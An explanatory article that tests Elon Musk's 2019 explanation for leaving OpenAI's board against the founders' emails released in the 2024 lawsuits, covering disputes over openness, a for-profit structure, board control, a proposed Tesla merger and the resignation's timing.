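# Elon Musk's 2019 account of why he left OpenAI's board, compared with the emails released in 2024

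## What Musk and OpenAI said in public in 2018 and 2019

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and left its board in February 2018. He explained why he left in a few Twitter posts on 16 or 17 February 2019 (the date depends on the time zone). In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, and the two sides published private emails that he and his co-founders had written to each other in the years around his departure, which can be compared with his public explanation.

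Musk wrote that he had "not been involved closely with OpenAI for over a year" and had no role in its management or on its board. He had needed to focus on "a painfully large number of engineering & manufacturing problems" at SpaceX and, "especially", at Tesla. In his last post, he added that Tesla and OpenAI had been competing for some of the same people and that he had disagreed with some of what OpenAI's team wanted to do. For these reasons, he wrote, "it was just better to part ways on good terms".

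According to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2019), a newswire, Musk was replying to a follower who had mentioned OpenAI's new text generator. The newswire wrongly reported that Musk left OpenAI that weekend, but his first words, "To clarify", do read like a reply.

The explanation contains four claims, and they stand or fall separately:

1. Tesla and SpaceX needed his time.
2. Tesla "was competing for some of same people as OpenAI". He wrote "people", which takes in researchers and managers as well as engineers.
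3. He "didn't agree with some of what OpenAI team wanted to do". He named no plan and no person.
4. He and OpenAI parted "on good terms".

Musk did not rank his reasons; he wrote "Add that all up." Reporters differed on which mattered most. Gismatullin (2019), in *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX*, led with the disagreement, although the headline emphasized his workload. Christian, in *Elon Musk Quits Research Group That Built "Fake News" Generator*, guessed that the decision had more to do with time management than with ideology.

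Musk listed his reasons without ranking them, so every one could be true and the list could still mislead, if one reason outweighed the others and he gave it only half a sentence. The disagreement is the obvious candidate, because his wording is loose enough to fit almost any quarrel. It is easy to believe that he disagreed with his colleagues about something, but harder to tell what the disagreement was about and how much it mattered. His point about competition for people is more concrete, and at least one clear case supports it. Andrej Karpathy, a member of OpenAI's first research staff, was working on AI at Tesla by early 2018.

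### OpenAI's announcement of February 2018

OpenAI gave its own reason for Musk's departure on 20 February 2018, the day he told its employees at a staff meeting that he was leaving. Its blog post, *OpenAI supporters* (OpenAI, 2018), was mostly about funding. OpenAI welcomed a group of new donors, thanked the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman for a much larger contribution, and named three new advisers. It then announced that Musk would leave the board but "will continue to donate and advise the organization". OpenAI said that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict for Elon".

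Four directors remained:

- Sam Altman, who was president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator when he and Musk founded OpenAI, and who became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019.
- Greg Brockman, a co-founder who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and who is now OpenAI's president.
- Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, whom Musk had helped to recruit from Google.
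- Holden Karnofsky, the only one of the four who was not a co-founder.

The press accepted the stated reason without question. Huddleston (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*, repeated it the next day, linked it to Tesla's self-driving technology, and mentioned no disagreement inside OpenAI.

The two public accounts overlap only on Tesla, and they describe the conflict differently. OpenAI wrote of a "potential" future conflict, while Musk wrote that Tesla was competing with OpenAI and said what for. Musk's 2019 account also adds his workload and a disagreement. The disagreement is the more important addition, because the 2018 announcement gave no hint of one. Neither account mentions a dispute over money, OpenAI's legal form or who would control it. In March 2019, a few weeks after Musk's posts, OpenAI announced a change to its legal form, creating a capped-profit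 company whose investors could earn only up to a fixed multiple of what they put in.

OpenAI's silence in 2018 about any quarrel with Musk is probably not very significant. OpenAI, not Musk, wrote the announcement, and it did so to introduce donors and to prepare for heavier spending on staff and computing power. It would have been strange to publicize a quarrel with its most famous founder there. Musk had less reason for tact when he answered a stranger on Twitter a year later, although he too stressed the good terms. The statement that he would keep donating seems to have held at least in part, since Musk later told a court that he had contributed until September 2020.

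### Why the disagreement was not about GPT-2

GPT-2, the text generator that set off the exchange, could write several convincing paragraphs of invented news from a prompt of a sentence or two. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the laboratory would withhold the full model for fear of malicious use and release a much smaller one.

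Musk posted within three days of the GPT-2 announcement, and some outlets linked his departure to the model. In Christian's headline, Musk quits the group that built the generator, and the Daily Caller News Foundation wrote that he was leaving after OpenAI had developed it. But OpenAI had announced his departure in February 2018, almost a full year before it announced GPT-2, as Gismatullin correctly noted that same weekend. Musk's past tense also fits this timeline, since he wrote that he *didn't* agree with what the team *wanted* to do. He may also have disliked how OpenAI handled GPT-2 in February 2019, but that cannot be why he left the board a year earlier.

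On 16 February 2019, Musk said he had not been closely involved with OpenAI for "over a year", but his departure from the board had been announced on 20 February 2018, four days less than a year earlier. Either he was rounding up, or his close involvement had ended before he left the board.

### The lawsuits of 2024

Musk went to court five years after the posts. His *Complaint* bears the San Francisco Superior Court's stamp of 29 February 2024, though some press accounts put the filing in March. In it he accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaking what he called the Founding Agreement. He alleged that this agreement required OpenAI to be a nonprofit that developed artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of humanity and shared its technology openly unless safety weighed against it. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically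 valuable work. Musk pointed to OpenAI's December 2015 certificate of incorporation, under which the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person".

In his complaint, Musk placed the breach in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and kept its design secret. He said OpenAI had done its early research in the open and had still published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020. If so, the 2018 disagreement he mentioned in his 2019 posts was unlikely to be about a turn to secrecy.

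Musk filed a second *Complaint* (2024) in federal court on 5 August 2024, with counts that included fraud and violations of federal racketeering law. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Accuses Sam Altman of Mishandling OpenAI in New Suit* (2024) quotes his allegation that Altman and Brockman "intentionally courted and deceived" him into founding and financing the laboratory. Within six months, his case had changed from a promise broken in 2023 to a deception at OpenAI's founding. Changing legal theories is ordinary in litigation and doesn't show that either version is false, but it does mean that neither complaint can be taken as a plain statement of what he was thinking in February 2018.

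Musk and Zilis's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) widened the federal case to twenty-six counts on 14 November 2024 and added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, as a defendant. The case ended in May 2026 when the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026).

Musk's co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis appears often in the emails. She relayed messages between him and OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, later sat on OpenAI's board, and has children with Musk. Her notes from those years are valuable because she was talking to both sides, but she also reported to Musk.

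### The 2024 releases

The founders' emails reached the public in three sets, and each time one of the opposing parties chose what went in.

OpenAI was the first to release emails, on 5 March 2024, five days after the first lawsuit. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, a post signed by Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and two other co-founders, OpenAI (2024) argued that Musk had wanted either full control of a for-profit OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and that he left after getting neither. The post's evidence is four email exchanges from 2015, 2016 and 2018. None comes from 2017, the year in which OpenAI says he demanded majority equity and the role of chief executive, so readers in March 2024 had no documents to support this central part of its account.

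Emails from 2017 became public in November 2024 with the amended federal complaint. Musk and Zilis incorporated exhibits that their lawyer, Marc Toberoff, had attached to a declaration, so Musk's side selected the emails.

OpenAI replied on 13 December with *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), a timeline from 2015 to 2023 supported by further emails and by text messages between Brockman and Zilis. All three sets are now in an online compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, where a paperclip symbol marks items taken from OpenAI's posts.

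Names are missing throughout, and in the December post OpenAI also blacked out whole passages. On 21 July 2017, Brockman sent Musk a three-step path on which OpenAI would change from a pure research nonprofit to a for-profit that also made hardware. OpenAI blacked out everything between that list and his initials. Musk's message of 11 August 2017, in which he called OpenAI's victory at the video game Dota "the triggering event" for its next step, begins with a blacked-out line. The missing text may be only trade secrets or remarks about outsiders, but readers can't check.

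If an email appears in one of these sets, that is good evidence that its author wrote those words on that day, because both sides held copies of much of the correspondence and either would have gained by exposing a fake. Readers can also check the quoting where the sets overlap. In March, OpenAI quoted, with cuts, a November 2015 message in which Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. The compilation has the fuller text from the court documents. One of the sentences OpenAI cut is "This is real", which if anything makes the pledge firmer.

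The absence of an email proves far less than the presence of one. Lawyers choose exhibits that help their case, and this case was about whether OpenAI had broken its commitments to Musk. Musk said Tesla needed his time. Emails about production problems there would support that claim, but they have no bearing on what Altman promised him in 2015, so neither side had a reason to publish them. The 2024 releases therefore contain little about Tesla's factories, which is no evidence against Musk. Similarly, if no released email shows Altman objecting to one of Musk's proposals, he may have objected in an email that nobody chose to publish.

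He may also have objected in conversation, since much of the important business was never put in writing. In July 2017 Musk told Brockman and Sutskever that he had a "tentative game plan" and wanted to talk it through at the weekend. In December 2018 Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers had obtained through the lawsuit. According to Musk's filing, he wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic" in 2017. OpenAI put the longer passage beside it, in which Musk was talking about a move from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or a "C-corp". "B-corp" was the founders' shorthand for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and a C-corp is an ordinary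 company. OpenAI has a point about that passage, but its own two posts of 2024 are open to the same objection, since OpenAI picked every email in them.

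## The emails of 2016 and 2017: openness, profit and control

In his 2019 posts, Musk did not say which plans he had disagreed with. The emails of 2016 and 2017 cover three possible subjects of that disagreement: how much research OpenAI should publish, whether it should become a for-profit, and who should control it. He mostly agreed with his colleagues on the first two, but they fell out over control.

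### Openness

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is missing from the published email wrote to Musk, arguing that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

Sutskever answered within the hour. He considered a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. It would therefore "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. OpenAI released the exchange in March 2024.

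Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, set that reply beside Musk's complaint that OpenAI had abandoned open-source technology. The reply weakens the complaint, but less than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI cut its quotation just before Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term", because it helped with recruitment. Sutskever's argument for secrecy was also about safety, so Musk was not agreeing to the commercial secrecy he accused OpenAI of in 2024.

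He accepted the same idea again that March. Brockman sent him draft answers for a fact-checker at *Wired*. They described giving research away as best for now but possibly not later, and Musk replied "Sounds good". In the released emails from 2016 and 2017, he never objects to how much OpenAI publishes, so the disagreement was probably not about openness.

### The move toward a for-profit

Musk doubted the nonprofit form before OpenAI existed. When Altman described his plan for a Delaware nonprofit in November 2015, Musk replied that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. He thought paying researchers a nonprofit salary plus stock in Y Combinator would muddle their incentives.

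The cost of computing reopened the question in 2017. In June Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, within a month or two. In July Sutskever proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 and estimated that AGI would ultimately require up to $10 billion in hardware. Musk was then giving OpenAI about $20 million a year.

On 13 July Brockman met Musk and texted Zilis about it the same evening. They had discussed a merger with Cerebras, an AI chip start-up, and then OpenAI's structure. Musk had said that the nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now", and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. This is Brockman's summary rather than Musk's own words, but he was writing to someone close to Musk who could easily have checked it. It also fits the messages that followed. A week later, Sutskever's regular update to Musk listed "Designing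 the for-profit structure" among the next tasks. The day after that, Musk sent an article about China's AI ambitions with the comment "Maybe another reason to change course". Brockman answered with his three-step path, in which the second step was the for-profit and the third was an undated "government project".

By September Musk was pushing for the change himself. In call notes that OpenAI published in 2026, he called it a "top priority" for the coming weeks. He wanted the nonprofit to continue "in some form" and agreed with Sutskever that the new company should be bound to the mission. He also said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up. On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, acting on his instructions, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. OpenAI says this was to be its new structure.

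So Musk was not opposed to a for-profit in the summer of 2017. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the federal case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, has described his position differently in two orders. Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) mentions evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote that he had insisted throughout on a "philanthropic endeavor". In the call notes, Musk had applied that phrase to a B-corp or C-corp.

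### Seven open questions

Just after midnight on 28 August, Zilis sent Musk a summary of a weekend conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. She said she was not advocating for any of it. They had seven unanswered questions:

1. Did Musk require absolute control, or could the others overrule him if literally everyone else disagreed?
2. How long would his control last, and how would it end?
3. How much time did he want to spend on the company, and how much could he afford?
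4. What would he do with that time? They most needed help with hardware.
5. How would his time relate to his control? They accepted more control for more time, but not more control for less.
6. How should they divide the equity? Brockman still leaned toward equal shares.
7. How much should they raise? They wanted much more than $100 million, because the data center alone would cost that.

Zilis singled out one point as non-negotiable for them. Whatever happened to the founders, no one person could have absolute control of AGI, and power had to be spread out after the first two or three years. She thought they would accept "near full control" for Musk at first if he worked five to ten hours a week. She also thought Brockman and Sutskever would each want more than a tenth of Musk's stake, though not much more. (The fraction appears as "110" in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman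 and OpenAI blog)*, which has lost the slashes.)

Musk replied seven minutes later, "This is very annoying". He asked Zilis to encourage them to start a company and said he had "had enough".

In court Musk used this exchange as evidence that he gave his money on condition that OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. It is weak evidence, because none of the seven questions is about whether to become a for-profit. Everyone in the conversation assumed OpenAI would. Musk was more likely annoyed by the haggling over control, time and shares. The note better supports another part of his 2019 account, that his other companies needed his time, since his co-founders were already asking how many hours he could spare.

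### Equity and board seats

The talks continued despite Musk's reply. On 4 September Zilis and Brockman exchanged texts about a proposal that would always give Musk three board seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was more. One of them wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" percent. OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis, but the forum archive attributes it to Brockman. It is a secondhand account of Musk's position in either case, written by his own go-between if it came from Zilis and by someone negotiating against him if it came from Brockman.

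That proposal gave the board all the power, so a majority stake would have mattered mainly for money. Zilis asked what power a given percentage of shares would bring. OpenAI says Musk told his co-founders on a call that he did not care about equity personally but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. It offers no document from the time for that remark.

An email Musk wrote to Sutskever and Brockman at 12:40 am on 13 September is a better source on control. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three board seats, elected by common stockholders. The first round of investors, in which Musk would hold a supermajority, would appoint "four (not three)". Musk would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to 12 people, or more likely 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With 16 members, he wrote, "we would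 have 7/16 votes and I'd have a 25% influence", which was the least he was comfortable with. By "we" he evidently meant himself and his three co-founders.

The arithmetic works as follows, if Musk's appointees vote with him:

| Size of board | Musk's four seats | All seven founders' seats |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 88% |
| 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 16 | 25% | 44% |

Musk could have kept his majority for as long as he liked, because nothing in the email would have forced him to let the board grow. A single new director would have ended the majority, but the email required all but one of the existing directors to agree to any newcomer. Two votes on a board of seven could therefore keep an eighth person out, and Musk would have had four. The other founders could block newcomers too, but that would only have preserved his majority. The email does show that he intended to dilute his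 control, and he added that if everyone they invited onto the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

Altman similarly testified in 2026 that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was a defendant, and the emails of September 2017 do not mention such a refusal, but they do show that his co-founders worried Musk would not give up control.

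### The break of 20 September

At 2:08 pm on 20 September, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had signed. They wrote that they had been about to make their final commitment the day before, when they realized they had withheld several concerns for fear of losing Musk and Altman as partners.

Their main objection was that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they answered that the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, although he also said he hated the job. They feared that he would choose to keep his control if the company made real progress, whatever he intended at the time.

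Musk had also argued that his co-founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed because they thought that once a company was truly on its way to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual, and a threat to resign would have little effect. OpenAI existed partly because its founders feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". The co-founders saw no sense in building a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

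They offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire. But they admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier. They also questioned Altman's motives, telling him that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and asking whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation". When OpenAI summarized the email in December 2024, it quoted only the parts about Musk, though it printed the full text below.

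The email ended with a request that all four meet that day. Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that "discussions are over". He told them to "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up.

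Musk then added that this was not an ultimatum to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. OpenAI's post gives 2:17 pm as the time of all three replies, but the court document, as transcribed in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, gives 3:08 pm for Musk's second message and 9:17 the next morning for Altman's.

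OpenAI's version, that "We rejected Elon's terms", is therefore slightly oversimplified. Sutskever and Brockman refused to go ahead with the structure as it stood. But they wrote that they hoped to resolve their concerns and keep working with Musk, and he ended the negotiation.

### Back to the nonprofit

Two days later Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee they would not leave to do something else. Altman was also happy to keep it, but he had lost a lot of trust in them and wanted ten days away to think. Brockman and Sutskever believed donations could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions.

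According to OpenAI, the guarantee was never given. It says that in early October Zilis passed on Musk's conditions: two more board seats for him, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. Brockman and Sutskever considered the conditions and did not agree to them. Zilis also told them that a B-corp with Musk was still possible, but not for six to nine months, which would give him time to work on producing Tesla's Model 3. OpenAI's own account therefore supports Musk's claim that Tesla needed him.

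Musk did cut his funding. The 2026 order puts his regular gifts at $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and he testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". He kept paying the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020. The timing is less clear. OpenAI says he withheld money in the middle of the talks and that Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations. In his email, Musk announces the halt as he ends the talks. If OpenAI is right, he may have used the money as leverage while the terms were still being negotiated.

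### What the break says about his departure

OpenAI reads the emails as showing that Musk wanted a for-profit under his control and left when he could not have it. The call notes, the company he registered and the email about board seats all support the claim that he wanted control of a for-profit. Musk argues, as he did at trial, that his control would have shrunk as the board grew. He also says he told the others to stay a nonprofit or leave. His emails contain both points, but he offered the nonprofit as an alternative only after his co-founders had objected to his control of the for-profit. His message of 20 September is therefore poor evidence that he had been defending the nonprofit all along.

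The break confirms that there was a serious disagreement, as Musk said in 2019. His wording fits it awkwardly, because he wrote that he disagreed with what the *team* wanted to do, whereas in September 2017 the terms were largely his and the team disagreed with them. The wording fits better if he meant what he accused the team of doing that day, which was using his money to create a start-up.

It is harder to say that the break caused his resignation, which came exactly five months later. His colleagues had returned to the nonprofit, one of the two options he had given them, and he stayed on the board. If OpenAI's account of October is right, he was asking for more board seats, which suggests he was not yet planning to leave. The founders also had new things to argue about before he left, including a proposal to join OpenAI to Tesla and a plan to raise money through an initial coin offering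 (ICO), a public sale of digital tokens. Still, the quarrel may have made him less willing to spend time on OpenAI, which would fit his February 2019 remark that he had not been closely involved for "over a year".

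## The emails of 2018 and early 2019: funding, Tesla and the resignation

After the for-profit talks collapsed in September 2017, OpenAI was still a nonprofit that could not pay for the hardware its founders wanted. By January 2018 they were considering raising the money with an ICO, or token sale. OpenAI says it would have used a for-profit subsidiary to raise $10 billion this way. Zilis later described the ICO to Musk as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so the buyers would presumably have been prepaying for computing power.

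On 21 January Altman warned Musk that some of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the ICO and its possible side effects. He planned to consult the whole staff the next day, in confidence. Ten days later Musk rejected the idea, although OpenAI says he had supported it in mid-January.

### The warning of 31 January

Early that afternoon Karpathy, by then at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of the papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google had submitted 83, and the strongest universities 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk forwarded the message to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, adding that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

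Musk would not support the ICO, which he thought would cause a "massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI and everyone associated with it. He was still skeptical of cryptocurrency in 2026, when he testified that most cryptocurrencies "are scams" (Fortune, 2026). He saw only two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI work, and perhaps both at once. He thought expanding OpenAI would take far more donations and some highly credible new directors, because the current board situation was "very weak".

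Musk wrote that he respected his colleagues' abilities but was "not happy with how things have been managed". He said that if they fixed this, he would become much more engaged, and that otherwise his engagement would "drop to near zero" and he would publicly reduce his association with OpenAI. He refused to be in a position where "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality".

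This is the best evidence in the 2024 releases of what Musk was thinking shortly before he left, and it fits awkwardly with the first reason in his 2019 posts. In 2019 he said he had needed to focus on Tesla and SpaceX. In January 2018 he said he had "had trouble engaging with OpenAI in recent months" because of how it was managed, and he did not blame his other companies. He may have stressed the problem his colleagues could fix. But he also offered them much more of his time if they fixed it, so he evidently thought he could find the time.

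### Brockman's reply

Brockman answered that night. He agreed that OpenAI had to change course but thought the best future would come from "a major expansion of OpenAI". He immediately gave way on the ICO, writing that Musk's decision "matches the evolution of our own thinking".

The ICO fits Musk's 2019 wording better than anything else in the emails, since the team had wanted to do it and he came to oppose it. But it is unlikely to be why he left, because his colleagues had dropped it, or were about to, three weeks before he announced his departure.

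Brockman was optimistic about funding. He reported some interest in donating among the people OpenAI was talking to, and a "very large appetite for investments". Altman was working on a way to raise funds without a public offering. Brockman suggested six candidates for the board, whose names OpenAI has blacked out. He wanted to build custom AI hardware, a massive data center and the best software team, and to grow from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He dismissed the conference chart because OpenAI did not encourage its staff to write papers. He also said that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only" over pay, which would have left it exposed to any richer employer, including Tesla.

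Brockman wrote in his email that to keep the moral high ground, OpenAI must try its best "to remain a non-profit", a line that became important in court. Musk cites assurances like this one as evidence that his co-founders deceived him. The line gave him some reason to think the nonprofit would survive, but Brockman promised only to try. Brockman had also just told him about all the people who wanted to invest, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell.

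### Tesla as a "cash cow"

Five minutes after sending his warning, Musk asked Karpathy what he thought made sense. Karpathy replied just before midnight with an argument about money:

1. Research at the cutting edge is expensive. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing, and Google's parent company could easily afford it out of a profit of about $20 billion.
2. Progress comes mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure. Anyone can copy a published algorithm almost immediately, but an algorithm achieves little without scale.
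3. OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not reach Google's scale with its current funding. If it kept publishing anyway, it might be helping Google for free.
4. Becoming a for-profit would attract investors, but building a product from scratch would distract from research, and investors might push in the wrong direction.
5. The most promising option was therefore for OpenAI to "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI's expertise would speed up Tesla's work on self-driving cars, and the revenue from selling those cars would pay for AI research.

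Karpathy thought Apple or Amazon would be a poor fit. He saw no other option that might bring in money on Google's scale within a decade.

At 3:52 am on 1 February, Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman, writing that "Andrej is exactly right". He and Andrej Karpathy both thought that only Tesla "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". Musk thought that even Tesla's chance was small, but added, "It just isn't zero".

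OpenAI wrote in its December 2024 timeline that in January 2018 Musk had predicted certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla". This combines two emails. On the afternoon of 31 January, Musk still named expanding OpenAI as a possible path, and he ruled it out only overnight, after reading Karpathy's argument. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers mistakenly attributed the "cash cow" proposal to Musk and placed it among the 2017 discussions. The phrase was Karpathy's, from 2018, though Musk adopted the idea without reservation.

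The idea of OpenAI joining Tesla dates back to 2017. OpenAI says Musk began pressing for a merger within weeks of the September break and promised a billion-dollar budget right away, but it has published no document from the time that confirms the figure. Brockman's private notes of 6 November 2017 support the rough date. According to them, Altman suggested telling Musk he was welcome to pursue AI inside Tesla, and that they should revisit the matter if it became "weirdly competitive". Sutskever did not want Tesla to be their only strategy.

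The emails therefore make Musk's second claim look true but incomplete. In 2019 he wrote that Tesla had been competing with OpenAI for some of the same people. A year earlier he had told his co-founders that Tesla was the only realistic way to achieve OpenAI's founding goal. If he believed that, he had a reason to leave OpenAI even without any competition for staff.

Musk could fairly answer that he was offering to rescue OpenAI, since Tesla would have paid for its research under Karpathy's plan, and that Tesla and OpenAI became rivals because his colleagues refused. OpenAI says that he seemed likely to build a competitor at Tesla regardless. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Sutskever and Brockman had already pointed out in September that Tesla's duty to maximize shareholder returns did not match OpenAI's mission. That objection also weakens Musk's later case, because it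 is hard to see how he could have insisted on an independent nonprofit while urging it to attach itself to a publicly traded carmaker.

The narrower point about hiring also has some support. On 25 March 2018 Zilis told Musk that Karpathy had three job candidates, and that one or two might come in to meet him that week. She did not say where they worked. Karpathy was also drafting an announcement, apparently for Tesla, that would present a "full-stack AI lab".

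### The resignation and its date

The emails released in 2024 include none between 1 February and 25 March 2018, when Musk decided to leave and told the staff. Readers therefore have to infer his reasons at the time from what he wrote about three weeks before he left.

When OpenAI announced Musk's departure on 20 February, it listed a board of four without him. But in her note of 25 March, Zilis told him that he was "still technically on the board" and needed to send Altman a one-line resignation. She drafted it for him, effective 20 February. Gonzalez Rogers also uses that date for his resignation, while OpenAI (2025) gives 21 February in its motion for summary judgment.

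The one-day difference hardly matters, but the late paperwork suggests that nobody was in a hurry to remove Musk's name from the records, and that he had not quit in anger with a letter of resignation.

### Were they on good terms?

Musk and OpenAI stayed in touch. Altman was happy for Zilis to join the board, but she advised Musk that she should remain an "ambiguous advisor" for now. In April she told Musk that she had moved most of her OpenAI hours to Tesla and Neuralink, his brain-implant company, and offered to move some back for "OpenAI oversight". Altman and Brockman had asked her to join an informal advisory board.

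On 2 April Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles due to be published the following week. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. In the draft, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research for reasons of safety and security, and it did not promise to remain a nonprofit. The exchange shows that Altman still wanted Musk's opinion and that Musk was not inclined to argue, but a two-word reply is weak evidence that he had considered all of this.

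Altman and Musk were still friendly on 17 December 2018. Altman sent Musk a long update on OpenAI's work with video games, robot hands and language, and mentioned a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. He wrote that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years. Musk replied "Sounds good" five minutes later and offered to meet that Wednesday evening in San Francisco.

Nine days later he wrote to Sutskever and Brockman under the subject line "I feel I should reiterate". He said that without "a dramatic change in execution and resources", the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind or Google was 0%, "not 1%". He thought several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX. He ended the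 email by saying he really hoped he was wrong.

In March 2024, OpenAI wrote that Musk had put its probability of success at 0 when he left. The earliest email in the 2024 releases in which he gives OpenAI a "0%" chance dates from ten months after his departure. There are still good reasons to believe OpenAI. That email's subject line implies that he had said something similar before, and on 1 February 2018 he had called Tesla the only path whose chance "just isn't zero", which implies that he thought OpenAI's chance on its own was zero. But OpenAI's shortened version omits his condition. He was predicting failure if nothing changed, and the change he wanted was partly in how his former colleagues ran OpenAI.

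Seven weeks after that email, Musk wrote on Twitter that he and OpenAI had parted on good terms. This is a largely accurate description of how they treated each other. OpenAI conceded in 2026 that the split "seemed amicable" for a time, even though by then it had a strong incentive to say otherwise. It added that Zilis had helped it cope when Musk occasionally "lashed out". But neither side had much faith in the other. Brockman had written in his private notes in November 2017 that "we want him out", and Musk thought OpenAI would fail.

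### What Musk knew about the capped-profit company

Between leaving the board and writing his 2019 posts, Musk heard about OpenAI's plan for a for-profit arm at least three times. In March 2018 Zilis told him that OpenAI had given up the ICO and that Altman was considering letting four or five large companies invest, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. In April she reported that OpenAI would sell equity with "a fixed maximum return" through an unusual subsidiary. Altman hoped to begin the first round within four to six weeks, with most of the money probably coming from Reid Hoffman. On 31 August, Altman sent Musk a term sheet for the new company, OpenAI LP. Musk did not reply. According to the live report *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, he said of the four-page term sheet at the trial, "I didn't read the whole document".

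All three messages came after Musk left, so they cannot show that he left over the capped-profit plan. The closest thing to it that he had seen before leaving was Brockman's passing remark that Altman was working on a new way to raise money. The messages do show that when Musk posted in February 2019 that he had disagreed with some of what the team wanted to do, he had known for almost a year that OpenAI intended to take investors. He may have left this out because OpenAI had not yet announced the plan, or because he did not mind it.

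On 6 March 2019, less than three weeks after the posts, Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement and asked whether he had "Anything to add/edit". Altman wrote that OpenAI had already raised its first round and was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment, and that he wanted Musk's advice on it. Musk did not reply to this message either.

Musk later argued that OpenAI's disclosures were "bare bones" and that the cap on profits was "illusory". Gonzalez Rogers agreed that there was no evidence Altman had told him the specifics of the cap, which she put at more than $250 billion, or told him that OpenAI had moved substantially all its assets out of the nonprofit. The draft in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* did inform him, among other things, that the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money and that the new company now employed most of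 OpenAI's staff. It left out the cap's dollar total and the transfer of intellectual property.
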